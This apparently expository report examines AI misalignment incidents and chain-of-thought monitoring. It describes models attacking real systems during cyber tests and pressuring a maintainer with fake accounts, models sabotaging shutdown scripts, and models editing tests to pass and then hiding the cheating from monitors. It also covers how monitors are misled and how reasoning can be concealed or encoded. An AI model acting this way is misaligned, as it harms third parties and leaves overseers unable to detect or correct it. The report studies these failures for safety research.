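A separate incident occurred in July, during tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world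 harm.

Anthropic's view of the motives changed over the following weeks. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. One reader replied that this defence needed a better account of what a model believes when its reasoning is motivated.

At the end of August, Anthropic named two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of solving the exercise. The September assessment kept both but called the first "biased reasoning". It also withdrew the July claim, because Anthropic had relied only on what Claude said it believed.

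### How Anthropic inferred the motives

Most of the evidence came from questioning the models and from resampling, which means editing a transcript and running the model again from that point. To test for biased reasoning, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real only about 1% of the time.

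Next, Anthropic edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful action stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by that route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

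The model also responded to reminders about which systems it was allowed to touch, but the effect faded quickly. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's continued activity made it more likely to keep going.

The same kind of test gave a different result for Opus 4.7. Evidence that the target was a long-established company made almost no difference. The model acted against the target in about 69% of runs without this evidence and 67% with it. A notice on the target's system that access wasn't permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the user lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed it had permission and almost never questioned that assumption. An observer who saw only the actions might have attributed the same motive to both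 models.

The internal research model stopped by itself in the original incident, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed up to ten further actions from the same point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. In another experiment, Anthropic told the model it could abandon a broken task without penalty. The model then quit in every run within four turns of finding that its original target was down. This fits narrow task pursuit much better than a wish to do damage.

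Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It investigated the causes using training data and comparisons between models. It found no single root cause, but thinks leaving some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training probably contributed. A version of the model trained on more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning in simulations.

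### What the models' internals added

Anthropic also used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, to look for signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a large body of text.

The T-lens found words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA explanations indicated that it was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The 19% is harder to interpret than the T-lens result because Anthropic gives no control for it and NLAs are known to invent details.

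Anthropic also applied NLAs to answers in which Mythos 5 told questioners that its actions were harmless. For about 4% of these answers (103 of 2,430), the NLA explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these explanations could just be describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that the environment was simulated.

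Anthropic had a better comparison for the internal research model. When asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, the model often said no but carried on anyway. Ten of 210 such answers showed a stable sign of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The difference is in the expected direction, but it rests on only ten answers.

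Anthropic calls all of this weak evidence. It says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet the investigation also showed that written reasoning can mislead. An automated monitor flagged only about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it could not. In that reasoning, the model stated that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that the activity was allowed.

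### What outside investigators concluded

AISI ran its own investigation using simulated versions of its test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This makes it less likely that the model was honestly mistaken. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

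They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test by saying the test wasn't real. Anthropic is more cautious about what its own simulations show. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

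XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations also disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being evaluated. A measure of unspoken suspicion should help to answer this question. The NLA measure could show whether the newer models suspect a test more often in one simulation than in another, but it couldn't show that their suspicion explains their good behaviour.

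Limited access also restricts what outside reviewers can establish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by the evaluation group METR, states that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's August report. For the four incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

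### When reading and rewording are enough

A year before these incidents, researchers at Google DeepMind investigated an alarming behaviour without interpretability tools. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had given models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script, which many people saw as a sign of self-preservation.

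In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of DeepMind read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote when it interfered with a shutdown. The model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task. Its instructions were to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but they didn't make clear which mattered more. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped interfering, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

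If these models had been acting to preserve themselves, stating the priority more clearly should have made little difference, so the experiment could separate the two explanations without locating either one in the activations. It worked because the models' reasoning indicated the right change and the models followed the clarified instruction. Mythos 5 was harder to understand because its stated reason was in doubt, but rewriting the model's input was still the most informative method.

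### Practical aims and the case for full understanding

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer a network's mechanisms in full. Poor results from sparse autoencoders were part of the reason. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, because the technical and practical barriers are too great.

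*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* proposes that researchers work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure their progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. In the shutdown case, a suitable task might be to predict which change to the prompt would stop the sabotage. The proposal also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and developing new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stresses work that researchers can test on today's models.

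Anthropic's 2026 investigations give some support to this approach. NLAs helped auditors even though nobody had first worked out the network's mechanisms, and the incident analysis relied mainly on methods that don't require access to activations.

Supporters of the ambitious programme reply that nobody can reliably predict which basic discoveries will matter. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used, and a requirement that research produce useful results within ten years might have excluded their work. One critic adds that proxy tasks favour whatever beats simple methods now, which may not be what produces understanding. On this view, NLAs are a poor compromise, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the statement may be invented.

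The audits lend this argument some support. The attribution graph that supported the NLA's account of the 491 case came from work on tracing mechanisms. Without independent checks, a fluent explanation of a model's motives is hard to tell from a good guess. Simple methods are also weakest when a model conceals its reasons well, and Anthropic's internal tools were too unreliable to settle what Mythos 5 believed. A full account of how the model reached its decisions might have settled it. That is a reason to want such an account, but it doesn't show that researchers can produce one, which Nanda doubts.

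*A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, which sets out DeepMind's plan, leaves some room for curiosity-driven research but asks researchers to set a time limit on it and then test what they have learned on a proxy task. Defenders of the ambitious programme object to the time limit, because work towards understanding whole networks could take many years to produce anything that such a task would measure.

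## Written reasoning as evidence of intentions

Anthropic's investigators trusted Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning more than any reading of its activations, even though the same reasoning had led an automated monitor to treat attacks on real systems as allowed. How well a chain of thought shows a model's intentions depends largely on whether the model had to write it to do what it did.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. The model can't do some tasks otherwise (necessity), and it tends to write out its reasoning on other tasks even when it doesn't need to (propensity).

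### Why hard problems require written steps

The argument for necessity starts from the fact that a transformer has to write a result down before it can process it through all its layers again. gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers, so no calculation can run through more than 24 layers in a row before the model writes a token, however long the prompt is. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning raises that limit to about 24,000 layers, and writing 20,000 tokens, the model's average on competition mathematics, raises it to about 480,000.

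When each step of a problem depends on the result of the previous one, a transformer will run out of layers on a long enough problem unless it writes down its intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues compare these written results to working memory. They conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought this way on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes. Only the first conclusion follows from the architecture. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings, but Korbak and colleagues observe that pretraining on human text gives models a strong habit of using language as people do.

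The way reasoning models are trained is a further reason to expect their reasoning to be candid. Before these models existed, users got a chain of thought by prompting a chatbot to think step by step, and the chatbot's training had pushed that text to look helpful and harmless, like any other answer. Training usually rewards reasoning models for the final result and does not directly reward how the reasoning looks. Their reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, including an intention to misbehave. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack". One that followed malicious instructions on a web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to.

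However, a model is more likely to need to write out its plans than its motives. Suppose a coding model has the goal of getting a high score and sets out to alter automatic checks spread over dozens of files. It may have to write out which files to change and in what order. Having the goal takes no long calculation, so the motive can stay in the activations while the text describes the changes in neutral terms. Korbak and colleagues accept that the written reasoning on a hard task might look entirely benign, with the incriminating part elsewhere. They think many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, would take planning that is hard to do without writing it out. But some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and there will be more of them as people trust models with more important work.

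A stated intention to deceive is therefore a strong reason for an auditor to investigate, but finding no such statement is weak evidence of good intentions unless the auditor has grounds to think the model couldn't have carried out a bad plan without writing about it.

### Whether models need the text and people can read it

Davies and Bearman's first of five conditions is that the model has a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning. Evaluators can test this by measuring how hard a problem the model can solve without a chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results.

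AISI measured a time horizon on competition mathematics, which is roughly how long a person needs for problems that the model solves half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. Even a much smaller increase would matter, because a monitor can't count on seeing the reasoning behind a problem that the model can solve without writing any. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a mode without reasoning, but Astra can still write very little when reasoning is switched on.

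The text must also be in language people can read. Davies and Bearman recommend scoring this from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a language model as the grader after checking its scores against human ones. There are signs that reasoning is becoming harder to read. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol and uses more unclear phrases, though a reader can generally follow it. When OpenAI published examples of reasoning from misbehaving agents in October 2026, it printed plain-language interpretations beside the originals. Google DeepMind, however, calls the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon legible and informative.

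Developers usually show outsiders only a summary of a model's written reasoning. In AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing. AISI had intended to rely on such summaries for monitoring in its cybersecurity evaluations.

### Tests of faithfulness

When a model can answer a question without writing out its reasoning, any reasoning it does write may only justify an answer it had already reached. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the remark.

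Suppose a model's answer changes on 50 questions when the cue is added, and its reasoning acknowledges the cue on 20 of them. The faithfulness score is then 40%. On the other 30 questions, the reasoning is an argument for C with no mention of the professor. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have changed without the cue, and researchers have to estimate how many changes the cue caused.

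Miles Turpin and colleagues published an influential version of this test in 2023, prompting models to explain their reasoning. They found that the models could give plausible explanations that left out what had swayed their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the approach to reasoning models in 2025 and found that these models don't always disclose such influences either.

These results are evidence against taking a chain of thought at face value, but they are weak evidence about whether a model could conceal a long plan. Following a hint takes almost no computation, so a model can do it without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues object that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate a model's propensity to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. A model might never mention a hint such as a professor's remark and still be unable to plan a complicated sabotage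 without writing about it.

A hint test can also miss other ways in which the text departs from the computation. Davies and Bearman describe three kinds of failure and a test for each:

| How the text misleads | How researchers test for it | What suggests a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model justifies an answer it has already reached | Plant a hint | The answer follows the hint and the reasoning doesn't mention it |
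| The model needs the extra tokens to compute with, but the words don't describe the computation | Change or remove parts of the reasoning | Performance doesn't fall as it should |
| The exact wording carries a hidden message | Paraphrase the reasoning | Performance falls although the meaning is the same |

They want developers to report all three before and after post-training, since a good score on one could hide a failure on another. The evidence on recent models is mixed. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its automated audits of Claude models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios.

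### Measuring what a monitor can infer

Perfect faithfulness may be more than oversight requires. A monitor needs the text to contain enough to predict what it is looking for, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures this directly. OpenAI assembled 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them, of three types:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
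- **Process.** The task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property.** Researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these evaluations, introduce a score called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean:

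g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases it passes. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in 100 more. A monitor that catches 80 of the cheats and passes 90 of the honest runs has a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25. If a model cheats in only 5 of 100 runs, a monitor that never flags anything has an ordinary accuracy of 95% but a g-mean² of zero.

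In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. One exception was Scruples, a test for sycophancy, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful decline, though it warned that much larger runs might behave differently.

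To study how model size affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, probably because a larger network can do more within its activations for each token it writes. A developer could therefore choose the small model and either generate the extra tokens or accept slightly lower ability. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a monitorability tax. The exact size of the tax is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each size only once and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend.

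OpenAI also improved monitorability by asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and giving the monitor the reasoning that the model wrote before it replied. This helped most where the original reasoning was short. Giving the monitor only the replies helped less, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies.

### What reasoning adds to watching actions

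Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if it reveals more than watching what the model does, and whether it does depends on the behaviour. If an agent deletes a company's files, the misbehaviour is usually clear from the action itself. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to recognise, because a model that fails a test on purpose can look exactly like one that lacks the ability. The reasoning may be the only part of the transcript that differs between the two.

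Auditors can also use written reasoning to learn what a model knew. For the Astra system card, AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to get harmful code into an outside software project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In a group of runs that were likely to provoke such attacks, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope, and often went ahead anyway. From its actions alone, an observer might have concluded that Astra hadn't thought about the limits. Its motive remains uncertain, because it also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated.

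OpenAI examines models' written reasoning for evidence of their aims as well as of misbehaviour. It uses a second model to look for metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. An auditor would need similar evidence to distinguish a coding model that values honesty from one that wants a high grade. The second model also judges whether this reasoning seems to have led to the behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledges that this judgment is an interpretation of the text and doesn't establish a cause.

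The same method can estimate how often a model's reasoning expresses suspicion that it is being tested. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra's reasoning expressed this suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found it in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore regards the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as weak evidence about Astra's alignment. Monitoring only Astra's actions would not have revealed this reason to doubt the results.

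Seeing a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse, as it did when a monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers compare monitors with and without access to the chain of thought, and include at least one test scenario with biased reasoning of this kind.

### Control over the reasoning text

Korbak (2025) gave two reasons for optimism in a November talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*: transformers have to write out difficult reasoning, and models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when told to. A March 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues seemed to support the second reason, concluding that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought.

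The study introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words related to the problem. The controllability score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning text in these ways probably can't keep a plan out of it.

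OpenAI ran the question-answering part of CoT-Control on three of its models. It compared reasoning of similar length, since longer text is harder to control. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the results were:

| Model | Chains of thought that obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared on all three benchmarks and for every type of instruction. AISI's own test of controllability gave higher figures but the same ranking, with 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

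Two of OpenAI's examples suggest how much this control can and can't hide. In one, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, which it could do because recalling a name needs no written steps. In the other, Astra was told to alternate between capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. This problem needed a calculation, and Astra changed only the capitalization, so the calculation was still readable in the text.

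A model that can control its written reasoning may never use that ability to deceive, but Davies and Bearman regard controllability as a likely prerequisite for deliberately misleading reasoning. Other developers have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman's review, Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview when it used the most effective prompt, and Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same length of reasoning.

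### How much monitorability Astra lost

OpenAI also ran Astra through an updated version of its 2025 evaluations, in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. On average, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Most of the gap arose because Astra tended to write short chains of thought that omitted the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes wrote none. The gap was especially large when both models ran at medium effort, because Astra wrote much less.

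In some environments, longer reasoning didn't close the gap in monitorability between Astra and Sol. One tested whether a patient's opinion affects answers to health questions. Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that opinion, which is the same failure that hint tests detect. On coding tasks that were impossible without breaking a rule, longer reasoning largely closed the gap, but Astra was still harder to monitor when both models reasoned briefly, partly because of its wording. Sol tended to write explicitly that it was bypassing the constraint, whereas Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

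Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's, partly because its final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, which is a real improvement. In another test, however, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything, including reasoning and actions, still did worse with Astra at most of the lengths tested.

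OpenAI then gave Astra a reason to evade monitoring. Astra could sometimes avoid detection, particularly by monitors that read only its reasoning, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is a fair point about evasion, since a model that can hide its reasoning on request may not be inclined to do so otherwise. But OpenAI's launch announcement said the whole finding that Astra is harder to monitor rested on tests that explicitly asked for evasion. The system card doesn't support this, because monitorability also fell in the ordinary evaluations.

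The two claims in OpenAI's defence also depend on each other. OpenAI was willing to release a less monitorable model partly because it considered the model better aligned. But some of the evidence used to interpret Astra's alignment tests, such as how often it suspects it is being tested, comes from reading its reasoning. If Astra writes down less of what it considers, a count of these suspicions may miss more of them. OpenAI notes that reasoning about oversight may not stay legible in the text.

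Anthropic has tried to measure such awareness with interpretability tools. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator used these tools to examine transcripts from automated audits, and a judge scored the transcripts. According to the pseudonymous cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The measure doesn't separate awareness the model wrote down from awareness it left unsaid. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, the 43% is a reason to distrust the audits, but readers can't tell in which direction to correct them.

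### Explanations for the decline

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking how its alignment training generalises. Training rewards results without grading the reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. Pachocki says monitoring should expose bad tendencies that depend on the abilities a model gains by reasoning in text, but not those it can act on without the text.

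Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes:

1. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning they want to leave alone.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
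3. Better pretraining has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

The Astra results fit the second and third causes well. Controllability rose sharply, and so did the difficulty of the problems that Astra could solve silently. OpenAI reports that the two changes are correlated, but it is still investigating why controllability increased. The increase was especially large during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it (for example, by penalising bad thoughts). It is also quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the increase, despite press reports that Astra uses recurrent depth.

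If greater ability is the main cause, the outlook is poor, because every developer is trying to make its models more capable. If the cause was instead an unintended effect of Astra's training, OpenAI may be able to reverse it in the next model. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. OpenAI says that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour, and that it is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read activations.

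### What developers disclose

Nearly all of these measurements come from the companies that built the models. Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They had begun with 21 things a developer could report and scored each on criteria including how informative it would be and how easily outsiders could verify it. They then chose at least one for each of their five conditions.

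| Condition | What developers should report | Result for all three |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists and the model needs it | Access to raw reasoning for qualified outsiders, with details of the architecture | Partial |
| People can read it | A legibility score | Partial |
| It is faithful | Results from all three kinds of faithfulness test | Partial |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial |
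| It adds to watching actions | Monitors' results with and without the reasoning | Full |

A partial mark usually means a developer covered only one method or type of task, published the result in a research paper rather than with the model, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Google DeepMind, for example, doesn't systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports, although its researchers have studied it elsewhere. The full marks are recent. In March 2026, OpenAI became the first developer to report the added value of reasoning with a standard release, that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

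Even a full mark doesn't make the companies comparable, because they use different tasks, definitions and settings. A reader can see that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol but can't tell whether it is harder to monitor than Claude Mythos 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon. Outsiders also can't repeat most of the tests without the raw reasoning. Publishing that reasoning could help competitors, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. However, several developers have given METR, which evaluates advanced models, limited access to raw chains of thought under agreed terms.

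Davies and Bearman worked only from public documents, and recommend that evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification body, repeat the audit with deeper access. They hope that publishing these figures would embarrass any company that lets monitorability decline, but they have some doubt because of Astra. OpenAI released the model despite the decline, and its disclosure attracted considerable criticism. In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises, but it didn't specify the limit.

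## Training models to reason and report openly

GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put little direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Developers who want readable reasoning may therefore have to train for it. But a model that is rewarded for good reasoning may learn only to write reasoning that its graders score highly.

### From watching the reasoning to grading it

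In 2022, before reasoning models existed, Tamera Lanham proposed externalised reasoning oversight. Language models had begun to do better on logic problems when prompted to work step by step, and Lanham suggested using those steps for safety. Researchers would develop tests of whether a model's written reasoning was authentic, build models that passed them, and check the reasoning for deception or power-seeking. If they found any, they could block the model's action or fine-tune the model to reason in ways people approved of. Lanham warned that such fine-tuning might teach the model to disguise its reasoning.

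One reader objected that testing for authenticity might be as hard as interpretability. Another pointed out that rewarding correct conclusions encourages a model to pack more meaning into each word than a person would, so its text could drift from ordinary language.

Process supervision takes the idea of approving the reasoning and turns it into a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with outcome supervision, which scores only the final answer:

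R_out = 1 if a checker accepts the answer, and 0 otherwise

R_proc = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r_t is the score for step t, given the question and the steps so far. Unlike R_out, R_proc can penalize a bad step even when the final answer is correct.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model on difficult mathematics problems: grading only the final answer and grading each step of the reasoning. For the second, people labelled each step of a model's solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers used about 800,000 of these labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these estimates. Four steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.81, but lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.17.

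When the reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its picks were correct. On mathematics and science exams too recent to be in its pretraining data, 72.9% were correct, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

Lightman and colleagues also expected process supervision to help with alignment, because it rewards a model for following reasoning that people endorse. Their experiments didn't test this, because the reward model only chose among finished solutions and the model that wrote them never learned from the scores. Mathematics is also an unusually easy case, since a labeller can check whether one line of algebra follows from another but can't check a sentence about the model's intentions in the same way. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that models that score individual steps can be biased or open to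 reward hacking.

### What happened when OpenAI penalised bad thoughts

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which tested both monitoring a model's reasoning and grading it. They began with OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, which was still in training and had to write code that passed a set of tests. The model found two ways to cheat that worked in almost every case: exiting the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the software skip them.

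GPT-4o, a weaker model, acted as the monitor. The researchers compared a version of the monitor that saw only the monitored model's actions and outputs with one that also saw its reasoning. They used a simple text search to find the true cases.

| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Average | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
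| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column probably understates the performance of both monitors. They were meant to flag any kind of cheating, but the text search could detect only these two kinds. The monitor that read the reasoning also caught cheats that worked on a single problem, such as decompiling a file that contained the solution. It flagged the skipped tests before OpenAI's staff noticed them.

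Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model that could edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. When the reward depended only on passing, the model cheated more and more, and wrote openly about doing so. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught almost every case.

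Next, they changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests without setting off this monitor. The resulting model solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the first one. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical example, the model considered possible fixes and files to check in its reasoning, then rewrote a test so that it would always pass.

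At first, the penalty was purely beneficial. Baker and colleagues could see when the model learned to hide its intentions only because they had designed tasks on which cheating was easy to measure, so a developer without such tasks might not know when to stop training. They also tried using the monitor as a filter instead of a penalty, generating up to 32 solutions and accepting the first one that the monitor passed. From about a quarter of the way through training, a growing share of the solutions accepted from the penalised model were cheats, while the share for the unpenalised model stayed low. However, midway through training, the unpenalised model often produced no acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

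Hiding the cheat was fairly easy in this experiment because the monitor didn't see the model's actions and editing a test takes little planning. A cheat that requires long reasoning might be harder to hide. But *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision* reports that models under this kind of pressure can learn to encode their reasoning as well as omit it.

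### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

OpenAI called the monitorability of reasoning "very fragile" in its summary of these results. Baker and colleagues suggested that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if their models are slightly less capable or more expensive to run as a result. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers now do roughly this. Developers can avoid this pressure more easily when they show users a separate model's summary of the chain of thought.

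This policy conflicts with an older view of process supervision. The research organisation Ought had called process supervision "safety by construction" because it rewards reasoning people approve of. Baker and colleagues point out that their penalty was a form of process supervision and made the reasoning less informative.

Training can also put pressure on a model's reasoning when nobody grades it. Baker and colleagues describe several ways this might happen. A penalty for long reasoning may lead the model to do more of the work in its activations. If users see summaries of the reasoning before choosing between answers, their choices may affect the reasoning. Even fixing flaws that let the model cheat could have a slight effect if a monitor finds them by reading the reasoning, because the cheats that remain are the ones the model didn't write about. OpenAI had been fixing flaws this way,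 though the researchers hadn't yet seen any harm from it.

Training on the final output may be the hardest of these pressures to avoid. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from July 2025, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated on a task. The model also stopped mentioning this in its reasoning, which was never penalised. They propose two mechanisms. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned for the output can carry over to the reasoning. The output also depends on the reasoning before it, so training reinforces whatever reasoning leads to an acceptable output.

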